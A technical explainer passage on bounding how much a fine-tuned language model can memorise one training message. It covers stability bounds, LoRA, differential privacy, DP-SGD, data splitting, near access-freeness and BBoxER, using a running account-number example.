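This guarantee doesn't depend on the training method, so it also covers Adam. The company can check how close the weights are to the minimum by computing the full gradient of the penalised loss. If the gradient has length g, the weights are within g/μ of the minimum. For μ = 0.01, if training stopped only once g was at most 0.00001, the remaining distance would add less than 0.01 nats to the bound.

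A penalty of 0.01 can still allow useful learning. If training lowers the average loss by 0.5 nats per token, the weights can move a distance of up to 10 from their starting values, which is enough to change some tokens' scores a lot. One message has little influence because it contributes only 1/10,000 of the training loss, while the penalty applies in full.

The bound depends strongly on the length of the feature vectors. If they have 4,096 components of typical size 1, then R is 64 and every bound in the table is 4,096 times larger. The company would need a penalty of about 41 to get back to 0.12 nats. Deng and colleagues give a bound for each message that uses its own feature length, but many language models normalise their features to similar lengths, so the certificates would barely differ between messages.

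Convexity alone doesn't prevent memorisation. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) found that models were most vulnerable to attack when only the final layer was fine-tuned. That layer can have tens of millions of weights, and if the penalty is weak or absent, the bound allows a lot of memorisation.

The restriction can also make the model less capable. Fu and colleagues found that training only the final layer of RoBERTa gave an average score of 61.8 on five language tasks, compared with 71.5 for full fine-tuning.

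The company might prefer to save several versions during training and release the one with the best test score. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) extends stability to the whole training path. Its general result adds up the limits on the gap at every step, which comes to 90 nats with the illustrative constants and a convex loss. The coupling gives a much smaller limit in the convex case. The gap at any step is at most the sum of all the pushes from the changed example, so the final bound of 0.006 nats applies to the whole path.

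But that compares each saved version with a nearby version on the other path. If the customer's message changes which version scores best, the company may release the model from the third pass instead of the first, and those two can differ much more.

### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

The company could apply the same penalty, with strength λ, while training the whole network. Like weight decay, it removes the stretching on shared examples once λ reaches β. With β = 100 and λ = 200, the penalised loss is strongly convex with μ = 100, and the bound is 2L²/(μn) = 0.0002 nats.

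However, such a strong penalty leaves little room for learning. The loss pulls the weights away with a force of at most L, while the penalty pulls them back with a force of λ times the distance. The weights therefore stay within L/λ of their pretrained values, and the loss on any text can change by at most L²/λ:

| Penalty λ | Maximum distance | Maximum change in loss from the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
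| 10 | 1 | 10 nats |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 nat |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 nats |
| 82,000 | 0.00012 | 0.0012 nats |

The last row uses the strongest curvature that Granziol estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model. A penalty large enough to cancel it would stop the model from learning anything useful. Training only the final layer avoids this problem because the loss is already convex in that layer's weights, so even a weak penalty makes it strongly convex.

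Weaker penalties still limit what the model can learn about the account number. With λ = 10, the probability the model assigns to the number can rise from 1 in a billion to at most about 1 in 45,000. As with gradient clipping, this limit relies only on the limited distance, and L must hold throughout the region.

### A theorem for fine-tuned models

Fu and colleagues tried to prove stability for full fine-tuning without adding a penalty. Their measure, taken from Schliserman and Koren's *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022), is the distance between the weights trained with and without one example, averaged over datasets, so a small value would not mean that every customer is protected.

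Their theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent with step size 1/β. It treats the loss as quadratic near the final weights w*, with curvature of at least μ in every direction. The average distance is then at most

√(2L‖w₀ − w*‖/β) / (n((1 − μ/β)^(−1/4) − 1))

With L = 10, β = 100, n = 10,000, μ = 1 and a distance of 0.3 from the pretrained weights, the bound is about 0.01, so the loss can change by at most 0.1 nats. Reducing μ to 0.01, with the other values unchanged, raises that limit to 9.8 nats.

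The theorem also assumes that every training example has zero loss at w*. Fu and colleagues justify this by noting that large models reach almost zero training loss. Together with the curvature condition, this assumption means that each example's loss has its minimum at w*. Removing the customer's message would then leave the minimum where it was, and the model would still learn the account number from the other 9,999 messages. The theorem therefore excludes the case that concerns the company, in which only one message contains the number.

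A second theorem covers training only a final linear layer to separate two classes. If the classes are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, the weights grow without limit, so Fu and colleagues compare only their directions. One term in the bound is proportional to (ln ln t)/ln t after t steps, so increasing the number of steps from 30,000 to 3 million reduces it by only a fifth. Limiting the difference in direction also doesn't limit the difference in log-loss, which depends on the weights' length too. For example, two sets of weights of length 10,000 whose directions differ by 0.001 are 10 apart.

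Their experiments don't isolate the effect of one example in a language model. In one, they randomly removed 10% of the training data and measured how much RoBERTa's scores varied between runs. The standard deviation averaged 2.75 points over five tasks, compared with 2.72 on the same tasks when they changed only the random seed, so this test detected almost no extra variation from removing data. They measured the distance after removing one example only for linear models on artificial data, where it shrank as the dataset grew.

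One of their methods for improving stability could increase memorisation. It first trains the model on the fine-tuning text without the labels, so that the main fine-tuning starts closer to its final weights. The starting point then depends on the customer's message, and the theorem doesn't cover what the model learned from that message in the first stage.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by keeping each pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and training two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. But the coupling bounds depend on L and β, and training fewer weights doesn't necessarily make these smaller.

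Multiplying B by A also removes the smoothness that the proofs require. Take a single weight w = ba. The slope of the loss with respect to b is a times the original slope, and the curvature is a² times the original curvature. Since a can grow without limit, so can the slope and the curvature. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, explain that the loss is not smooth in A and B even if it was smooth in the original weights. *DeCAF* (2025) proves by counterexample that smoothness can fail when both matrices are trainable. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that a limit on the gradient's random variation for the original weights likewise doesn't carry over to the adapter.

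An adapter can make a convex problem non-convex. If the original loss is −w, a step on a shared example never widens the gap between two runs. An adapter replaces w with the product ba, so the loss becomes −ba, and a gradient step of size α adds αb to a and αa to b. Any gap between two runs in the sum a + b grows by a factor of 1 + α at every shared step. Putting an adapter on the final layer therefore loses the stability guarantee that training the layer directly would give.

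If the total length of the adapter's weights stays at most V, the loss is smooth again, with a Lipschitz constant of at most LV and a smoothness constant of at most βV² + L. With V = 2, the illustrative Lipschitz constant rises from 10 to 20 and the smoothness constant from 100 to 410. Over 30,000 steps, the maximum stretching rises from a factor of about 10^13 to about 10^53, and the shared-start ceiling from 60 to 240 nats.

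Fixing one of the two matrices at random values and training only the other solves the problem, because the model's weights are then a linear function of the trainable ones. If the adapter is on the final layer, the loss is convex again and the penalised bound applies. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for such adapters, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(r/N) for rank r and N examples. This limits average error, not the effect of one example. With 65,536 trainable weights, and taking the theorem's remaining constant as 1, the bound is also informative only above about 38 million examples.

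Few trainable weights are still enough to store many secrets. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters to recall the phone number that belonged to each name in a list. They counted an answer only if the whole number was correct:

| Adapter rank | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 18.7% |
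| 16 | 84.8% | 37.8% |
| 64 | 100% | 59.3% |

These adapters were trained to memorise, so the results show what is possible rather than what happens in ordinary fine-tuning. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning have found much less memorisation with LoRA. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes and generated 1,000 texts from each model. When every paper appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned model paraphrased the training data, but almost none of those from the LoRA model did. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports less memorisation of canaries with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at similar accuracy.

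Wang and Li found almost no copying when they trained only the top of the model, which seems to contradict Mireshghallah and colleagues. But Wang and Li trained the two blocks below the final layer as well as that layer, so the loss was not convex. They also used a different test, which started each text from a single standard token. That test would probably miss an account number that the model produces only after the customer's own words. Xu and colleagues instead prompted their models with the names.

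## Can noise or data splitting give a guarantee that holds for every example?

Both can, but the strength of the guarantee varies enormously. The bounds so far limit how far one message can move the weights or the loss, and an attacker who holds the weights may recognise even a tiny movement. Differential privacy limits how much one message can change the probability of any result of training. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

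Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ for all neighbouring S and S′ and every set O of possible models

This ε is unrelated to the earlier bound on average drift. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ allows for rare failures. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues recommend a δ below 1/n in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). A company that published one of its n messages at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, so the definition gives very little protection when δ is that large.

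The guarantee also covers anything computed from the model, including its answers to any prompt and the result of any attack. It holds even if the attacker knows or controls all the other training data.

This is a form of stability. Do and colleagues note that it is equivalent to max-KL stability, and Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, describe it as worst-case stability. It also implies uniform stability if the loss is capped. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that with δ = 0, one example can change the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 by at most tanh(ε/2). For a loss capped at M, the limit is M tanh(ε/2).

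### What ε = 8 means for the account number

Suppose the company trains with ε = 8 and only one message contains the customer's account number. A model trained without that message contains no information about the number, so an attacker's best guess is right with a probability of one in a billion. Training on the message can multiply this probability by at most e⁸ (about 2,981) and add δ, so the attacker's chance is at most about 3 in a million, plus δ.

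Che and colleagues prove this for attackers who can prompt the model as often as they like. The bound depends on how many candidate numbers the attacker submits, not on how many prompts they use. With 1,000 candidates, the bound rises to 0.3%. It can't be improved in general, because Che and colleagues also construct a private procedure that reaches it.

The protection depends on how hard the secret is to guess in the first place:

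| Secret | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| Six digits | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.3% |
| Four digits | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 30% |

The table leaves out δ, which can matter more than ε. With δ = 0.00001, a common choice, the limit for nine digits at ε = 8 is 13 in a million, mostly because of δ. Anything the attacker already knows also weakens the limit. If the first four digits identify the bank branch, only five are secret, and the limit rises to 3%.

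Copies weaken the guarantee much faster. If two messages contain the number, ε doubles to 16 and the limit rises to about 0.9%. With three copies, the limit exceeds 100%. The company could avoid this by treating all of a customer's messages as one example, but the training procedure would then have to hide a larger contribution.

A number assigned at random starts with a loss of 20.7 nats, and training on it can lower its average loss by at most about 8 nats if δ is tiny. The same ε gives a nearly vacuous uniform stability constant, which is 25 × tanh(4), or 24.98 nats, for a loss capped at 25 nats. The two bounds differ because uniform stability also covers texts fixed in advance. A private procedure may make one known text much more likely whenever that text is in the data, but it can't do this for a billion possible numbers at once.

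Membership inference aims to recognise a known text, so ε = 8 barely limits this kind of attack. The attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, can be as high as 0.9993 with ε = 8, compared with 0.46 with ε = 1 and 0.05 with ε = 0.1. The limit of 0.46 explains why Feldman concludes that procedures with a small ε can't memorise individual labels, since a memorised label has a score of about 0.5 or more.

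### Adding noise to the finished model

The coupling proofs from earlier sections give one way to achieve differential privacy. The company trains as usual, adds random noise to the final weights and releases only the noisy model. The noise has to hide the largest distance that one message can create between two runs. *Differentially Private SGD with Non-Smooth Losses* (2021) points out that a parameter-stability bound limits exactly this distance, which is called the sensitivity.

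An average distance isn't enough here, because the noise also has to cover the unlucky runs. Wu and colleagues therefore shuffle the data and bound the distance for every possible order. For a convex, smooth loss and K passes with step size α, the sensitivity is at most Δ = 2αLK. For a strongly convex loss it is at most Δ = 2L/(μn). Adding independent normal noise to every weight then gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε below 1 if the standard deviation is at least

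σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

In the illustrative run, Δ would be 0.0006 if the loss were convex. With ε just under 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the noise would then have a standard deviation of about 0.004 per weight. Without convexity, the shared starting point still limits Δ to 6, but the standard deviation would have to be about 39 per weight. Fine-tuning moves all the weights combined a distance of at most 3, so noise that large would wipe out everything the model had learned.

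Training only the final layer with a penalty gives a much better result. With the constants from the previous section (feature vectors of length at most 1, a penalty of 0.01 and 10,000 messages), Δ is 0.028 at the exact minimum. The same ε and δ then require noise with σ of about 0.18 per weight. For a layer with 200 million weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 2,600, compared with the distance of 10 that training might cover. But a token's score depends on the noise in only one direction, so it changes by about 0.18. The average loss rises by at most σ²/2, or 0.017 nats per token. Even with full access to the weights, the attacker's chance of getting the account number right is at most about 4 in a billion. The model is still less accurate than it would be if the company trained every layer.

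A bound on the loss alone can also determine how much noise to add. *Stability Enhanced Privacy and Applications in Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Watson, Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2020) proves that for strongly convex losses, a uniform stability constant γ allows noise on the scale of √γ. The square root appears because such a loss rises at least in proportion to the squared distance from its minimum, so a loss difference of γ can correspond to a distance on the scale of √γ. Reducing γ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the noise only by a factor of ten.

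### Adding noise at every step

Abadi and colleagues rejected noise on the final weights for deep networks, because noise based on a worst-case analysis would destroy the model's usefulness. Their alternative, DP-SGD, limits and hides each message's influence during training. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It selects each message independently with probability q.
2. It computes the gradient for each selected message separately and scales down any gradient longer than C.
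3. It adds these gradients together, along with normal noise of standard deviation σC for every weight.
4. It divides the result by the intended batch size and takes a step.

DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth, because its proof compares the two datasets one step at a time, always from the same weights, instead of tracking how far two training runs drift apart. The shared messages have the same gradients in both datasets, and removing the changed message shifts the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, however steep or irregular the loss is. The noise hides that difference, and the proof adds up the privacy loss over all the steps as if every intermediate model were public.

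The guarantee therefore also covers Adam, since Adam can use the noisy gradients in place of the original ones. It still holds if any saved version of the model is released, and it does not depend on the constants that make stability bounds vacuous for ordinary fine-tuning.

ε grows roughly in proportion to q√T, where T is the number of steps. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the accounting method that Abadi and colleagues developed gives an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 for the best earlier method. For the company, this would mean batches of about 100 messages and 100 passes through the data.

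The factor q applies because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the customer's message, so the selection must be random and secret. Abadi and colleagues mention that programs usually shuffle the data and divide it into batches, but their proof assumes independent selection. A company that shuffles therefore can't simply quote the ε from that proof.

The noise is large in models with many weights. In the example above, the noise vector for a billion weights is about 126,000 C long, while the sum of 100 clipped gradients is at most 100 C long. Training can still work if useful gradients keep pointing in similar directions while the noise partly cancels out. If the company trains a low-rank adapter with 65,536 weights, the noise is only about 1,000 C long.

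### Sharing the noise or using it to hide a gap

Privacy proofs use noise to hide the difference between two runs, while coupling proofs cancel the noise so that they can measure that difference. If two coupled runs add the same noise at every step, it cancels when we subtract one set of weights from the other. The proof can then bound the distance between the runs, but the amount of noise doesn't affect the bound.

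*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* uses this kind of coupling for DP-SGD. Its lemma bounds the stability constant by (2LC/n) Σ αₜ for T steps of sizes αₜ, without assuming convexity or smoothness. The proof treats the two runs' updates as identical whenever the batch excludes the changed example. This is wrong once the weights differ, because the shared examples then have different gradients. The proof omits this difference in both the main text and the appendix.

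The ridge example from the section on numerical bounds shows that the error matters. With L and C both 10, the lemma would give a bound of 0.006 nats. But removing the changed message leaves one run on top of the ridge while the other slides down, and their expected losses on that message end about 19 nats apart. The example has no noise, but the lemma sets no minimum noise level. Convexity and smoothness would stop ordinary gradient steps from pushing two runs apart, but clipping each gradient can still do so when the model has several weights.

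The paper uses the lemma to explain why diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, leak more than generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a network that tries to spot fakes. That explanation lacks a valid proof, but the measurements don't depend on the lemma. On handwritten digits with ε = 10, membership attacks scored 0.60 against the diffusion model and 0.53 against the standard GAN, where 0.5 is chance. At ε = 1, the scores were 0.52 and 0.49. So models with the same ε can leak different amounts, since ε only sets an upper limit on leakage.

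*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) also follows a gap between two runs, but uses the noise to close it. Suppose the customer's message creates a gap of length s, and each later step adds normal noise with standard deviation τ to the weights. Shifting the noise in one run by a small distance a moves that run towards the other. The shifted noise is slightly less likely than ordinary noise, so the shift weakens the privacy guarantee by an amount proportional to a²/τ².

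Closing the whole gap s in one step adds s²/τ² to the bound. If m steps remain, closing s/m at each step adds a total of m × (s/m)²/τ² = s²/(mτ²). The noise therefore hides the message better when more steps follow it.

For one pass with noise of standard deviation σ on each gradient, their theorem bounds the Rényi divergence of order r, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, by

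2rL²/(σ²m)

Here m counts the steps from the message's use to the end of training. With L = 10, σ = 20, δ = 10⁻⁹ and 10,000 messages, converting this to ε gives:

| Position of the message | ε |
|---|---|
| Last | 6.9 |
| 100th from the end | 0.65 |
| First | 0.06 |

The company doesn't have to keep the training order secret. It could finish training on public messages, so that every customer's message comes well before the end. But it must release only the final model, because the proof relies on the noise added after each customer's message is used.

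The argument also requires that steps on shared messages never widen the gap. Feldman and colleagues ensure this by assuming a convex, smooth loss and a small enough step size. With a non-convex loss, the gap could grow faster than the noise closes it. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the method to randomly chosen batches and shows that, in the convex case, more steps need not increase the privacy loss. DP-SGD's usual accounting adds to ε at every step, but it remains valid for language models.

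### What private fine-tuning achieves

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* reports no measurable memorisation of canaries after private fine-tuning. Che and colleagues used a private version of Adam to fine-tune Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters. They tested values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and planted each canary up to eight times. Counterfactual memorisation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.006 in all 28 private settings, and they could not extract any canaries.

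Without privacy, the result depended on the number of copies:

| Copies of the canary | Memorisation without privacy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.178 |
| 8 | 0.552 |

Private training clearly reduced memorisation when a number appeared eight times in the training data. When a number appeared only once, the model memorised almost nothing even without private training, so this test provides little evidence about whether privacy protects such numbers. Most of the settings didn't test the theory either, because its limit on memorisation was far above any measured value. In eight settings with a small ε, the limit was low enough that a violation could have been detected, and none was found.

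A canary also has to be hard to guess, because otherwise recovering it would not be evidence of memorisation. For the model trained with ε = 4, Che and colleagues found that guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32% of the canaries below their threshold of about 9 bits of unpredictability. A random nine-digit number has about 30 bits, well above that threshold.

Other changes that come with private training can account for much of the improvement in such tests. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) tested four small language models with 20 canaries. It measured exposure, which rises by one bit each time a canary's rank among the alternatives halves. Before adding any privacy noise, the researchers increased the batch size from 4 to 32 and stored the model at lower precision. Average exposure fell by about 2 bits, largely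 because the larger batches meant an eighth as many updates. Adding DP-SGD then provided the formal guarantee but reduced exposure only marginally further. If DP-SGD is compared with ordinary fine-tuning that uses smaller batches, an effect of the batch size can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the noise.

Private training has a larger visible effect when memorisation is already strong. *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) inserted the phrase "My ID is 341752" ten times. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the phrase's exposure close to the maximum of 19.9 bits, while the private methods kept it much lower. Extending a single-example guarantee to cover all ten copies would multiply ε by ten, so this result is mainly empirical.

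Private training also reduces what the model learns. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems. With ε = 8, a private version of Adam achieved about a quarter of the accuracy gain from five passes of ordinary training, and about half the gain from two. Rare cases usually lose the most accuracy, as Feldman's theorem predicts.

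A company could use a private model to write synthetic messages and train other models on them. If the first model is differentially private, the synthetic messages have the same guarantee. If it isn't, they can leak private data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, test for such leaks by fine-tuning another model on the synthetic data. They also repeat canaries to make leaks easier to detect, which does no harm because canaries contain no one's private data. Such tests can expose a faulty implementation of DP-SGD, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is private.

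### Splitting the data

The company could split its messages into k disjoint parts and fine-tune a separate model on each. To answer each question, the service picks one of the k models at random. Changing one message affects only one model, so the probability of any answer changes by at most 1/k. This bound needs no assumptions about training and holds for any network, loss and optimiser.

With 100 parts, the expected loss on any text, capped at 25 nats, changes by at most 0.25 nats. That would be an excellent stability constant for ordinary fine-tuning. But if one model has memorised the account number perfectly, each answer has a 1% chance of revealing it, and an attacker needs about 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of obtaining it. In differential privacy terms, each answer has ε = 0 and δ = 1/k, and the δ values add up over repeated questions.

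Splitting the data into more parts doesn't solve the problem. Even with 10,000 parts of one message each, the attacker needs only about 23,000 attempts. Matching the limit of 3 in a million for a single answer at ε = 8 would take more than 300,000 parts. Each model would also have less data, which makes it less accurate and usually makes it memorise more from each message.

Choosing one model permanently would stop the risk from growing with the number of questions. The customer's message would then have only a 1/k chance of influencing the released model. But with 100 parts, the company would discard 99% of its data, and the 100 customers whose messages it kept would have no protection.

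Combining the models works better than picking one. Papernot and colleagues trained many classifiers on disjoint parts of the data, added noise to the counts of their votes, and used the winning labels to train a new model on public examples. A single training example can change only one vote, and the number of votes is fixed in advance. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy.

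### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed another way to combine models. They wanted to ensure that a model is unlikely to reproduce a copyrighted work unless a model that never had access to the work would also be likely to produce it. A model p is near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt x,

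p(y | x) ≤ 2^κ × safe(y | x) for every answer y

where "safe" is a model trained without that work and κ is a number of bits, which may depend on the prompt. The same condition could protect the customer's message. Differential privacy limits what training does to the whole model, while near access-freeness limits only the answers that the finished service gives.

One of their constructions splits the data into two halves and trains a model on each. The service gives every answer the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

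p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

If only one half contains the customer's message, the model trained on the other half is safe, and p gives any answer at most 1/Z times the probability that the safe model gives it. Z measures how much the two models' answers overlap. It is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they have no possible answer in common.

This protects a partly memorised number very well but fails when memorisation is nearly perfect. Suppose the prompt asks for the number, the safe model rates all billion possibilities equally, and the other model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong numbers:

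| Probability from the model that saw the message | Probability from the combined model |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 in a billion |
| 99% | 1 in 10 million |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the correct number is the only answer to which both models give any probability, so scaling raises its probability from one in a billion to 1. This still satisfies the definition, because 1/Z is a billion. The service could prevent this by refusing to answer whenever Z is too small, but a refusal would reveal that the two models disagree.

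Language models generate text piece by piece, which makes the problem worse. If the service combines the two models separately at every digit, it uses the safe model's one-in-ten probability for the correct next digit instead of its one-in-a-billion probability for the whole number. In the 99% case, the combined model then outputs the whole number with a probability of about 90%. It makes each correct digit slightly less than ten times as likely as the safe model does, and over nine digits these factors multiply to almost a billion. An attacker who asks for one digit at a time could achieve the same result.

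Aloni Cohen raised a related objection in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) by proving that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object to using such definitions in copyright law. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), they argue that copyright protects original expression, not every influence a work has on others. This legal distinction matters less for a private number than the arithmetic does. The construction also gives no protection if both halves of the data contain the number, and the service has to keep the two models' weights secret.

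### Tuning by a few comparisons

Labiad and colleagues limit how much information can pass from the data to the model. Their method, BBoxER, uses no gradients. It proposes a random change to the model, compares the current and changed versions on the whole dataset, and records only which did better. The next proposal depends on the earlier results and on random numbers chosen independently of the data. After b comparisons, there are at most 2ᵇ possible final models.

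This limits the chance that an attacker guesses the account number. The attacker makes one guess for each possible final model, so the guesses cover at most 2ᵇ different numbers. The customer's number was assigned at random, so the chance that it is one of them is at most 2ᵇ in a billion. With 11 comparisons, that is about 2 in a million, close to the differential privacy guarantee at ε = 8. The limit doesn't depend on how many messages contain the number, whereas the differential privacy guarantee weakens with every copy.

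But the limit doubles with each comparison and exceeds 100% at 30 comparisons. Labiad and colleagues usually made at least 150, which is enough in principle to record five account numbers.

They also bound the effect of changing a few examples directly. In a simplified setting, each of n examples casts an independent vote on which version is better. The probability that changing one example alters the final model is then at most

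3b/√(2πn)

With 10,000 messages and 150 comparisons, the bound is 1.8, which is vacuous. Reducing it to 1% would take more than 300 million messages. The bound also averages over random votes, so it doesn't hold for every customer in every dataset. If the other messages are evenly split, one message can decide the comparison.

Their separate theorem on extraction shows that no attacker can always identify the right dataset from a list of more than 2ᵇ candidates. The theorem concerns whole datasets, so it doesn't rule out recovering one message.

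In practice, one message out of 10,000 will rarely decide a comparison, and the measured leakage was low. Labiad and colleagues compared the methods on the same Llama model and mathematics problems:

| Method | Gain in test accuracy | Membership attack score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, five passes | 7.88 | 0.797 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, two passes | 3.79 | 0.608 |
| Private Adam, ε = 8 | 2.05 | 0.540 |
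| BBoxER, 300 comparisons | 1.97 | 0.499 |
| BBoxER, 1,200 comparisons | 3.87 | 0.505 |

With 1,200 comparisons, BBoxER matched the accuracy of two passes of ordinary fine-tuning, while the attack performed close to chance. Each comparison runs the models on the whole dataset, so BBoxER needs many more passes than ordinary fine-tuning, but less memory.

Labiad and colleagues also report that BBoxER changed the loss on the training examples much less than private Adam did, and they treat this as evidence of better protection. That comparison is less convincing because privacy noise changes the loss on every text, including texts the model never trained on. The tests also used ordinary mathematics problems with no planted random secrets, so they don't measure how well BBoxER would protect an account number.
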